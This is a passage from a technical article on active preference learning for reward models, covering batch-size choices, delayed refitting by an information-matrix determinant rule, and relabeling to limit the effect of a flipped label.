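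A direct test would flip one early label, rerun the selection at several batch sizes with everything else the same, and compare the final reward models. It should also report results at several label budgets. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of uncertainty sampling with noisy labels, cites earlier findings that a method that works at one budget can do worse than random selection at another.

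### Delayed refitting and fresh labels

A developer can refit whenever the data have become informative enough, instead of fixing the batch size. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do this for robots that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. Their algorithm collects unlabelled candidate pairs until the determinant of the information matrix would exceed its value at the last refit by a factor of 1 + C. It then picks comparisons greedily by log-determinant, repeating a pair if that is worthwhile, and stops early if a few comparisons are as informative as the whole set of candidates. People label the chosen comparisons, and the algorithm refits the reward.

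This produces small batches at first and larger ones later. If all the pairs differ by one unit along a single direction, λ is just above 1 and C = 1, the refits come after 2, 6 and 14 labels. Biyik and colleagues suggest a similar schedule, on the grounds that the first comparisons are the most informative. With T rounds and feature vectors no longer than 1, the number of refits is at most

d/log(1 + C) · log(1 + T/(λ·d))

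For 50 features, 5,000 rounds and C = 1, that is about 330. In exchange, the bound on regret grows by a factor of √(1 + C), or about 1.4.

The design also limits how a flipped label can affect later choices. Its information matrix leaves out v, so the labels don't affect which comparisons it picks from a given set of candidates. A wrong label can still change the candidates, because the robot's behaviour depends on the fitted reward.

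The theoretical version of Zhao and Jun's method works in rounds and uses the labels from each round to plan the next. At the end, it asks people to label all the pairs from those rounds again and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone, which meets the assumption behind the method's confidence intervals. Relabeling doubles the number of labels needed for the main rounds, but it also separates the two effects of a flip. A wrong label in an early round can lead the algorithm to ask about the wrong pairs, but it does not enter the final fit. A wrong label in the final set still changes the weights, but it cannot affect which pairs are chosen because selection has already ended.
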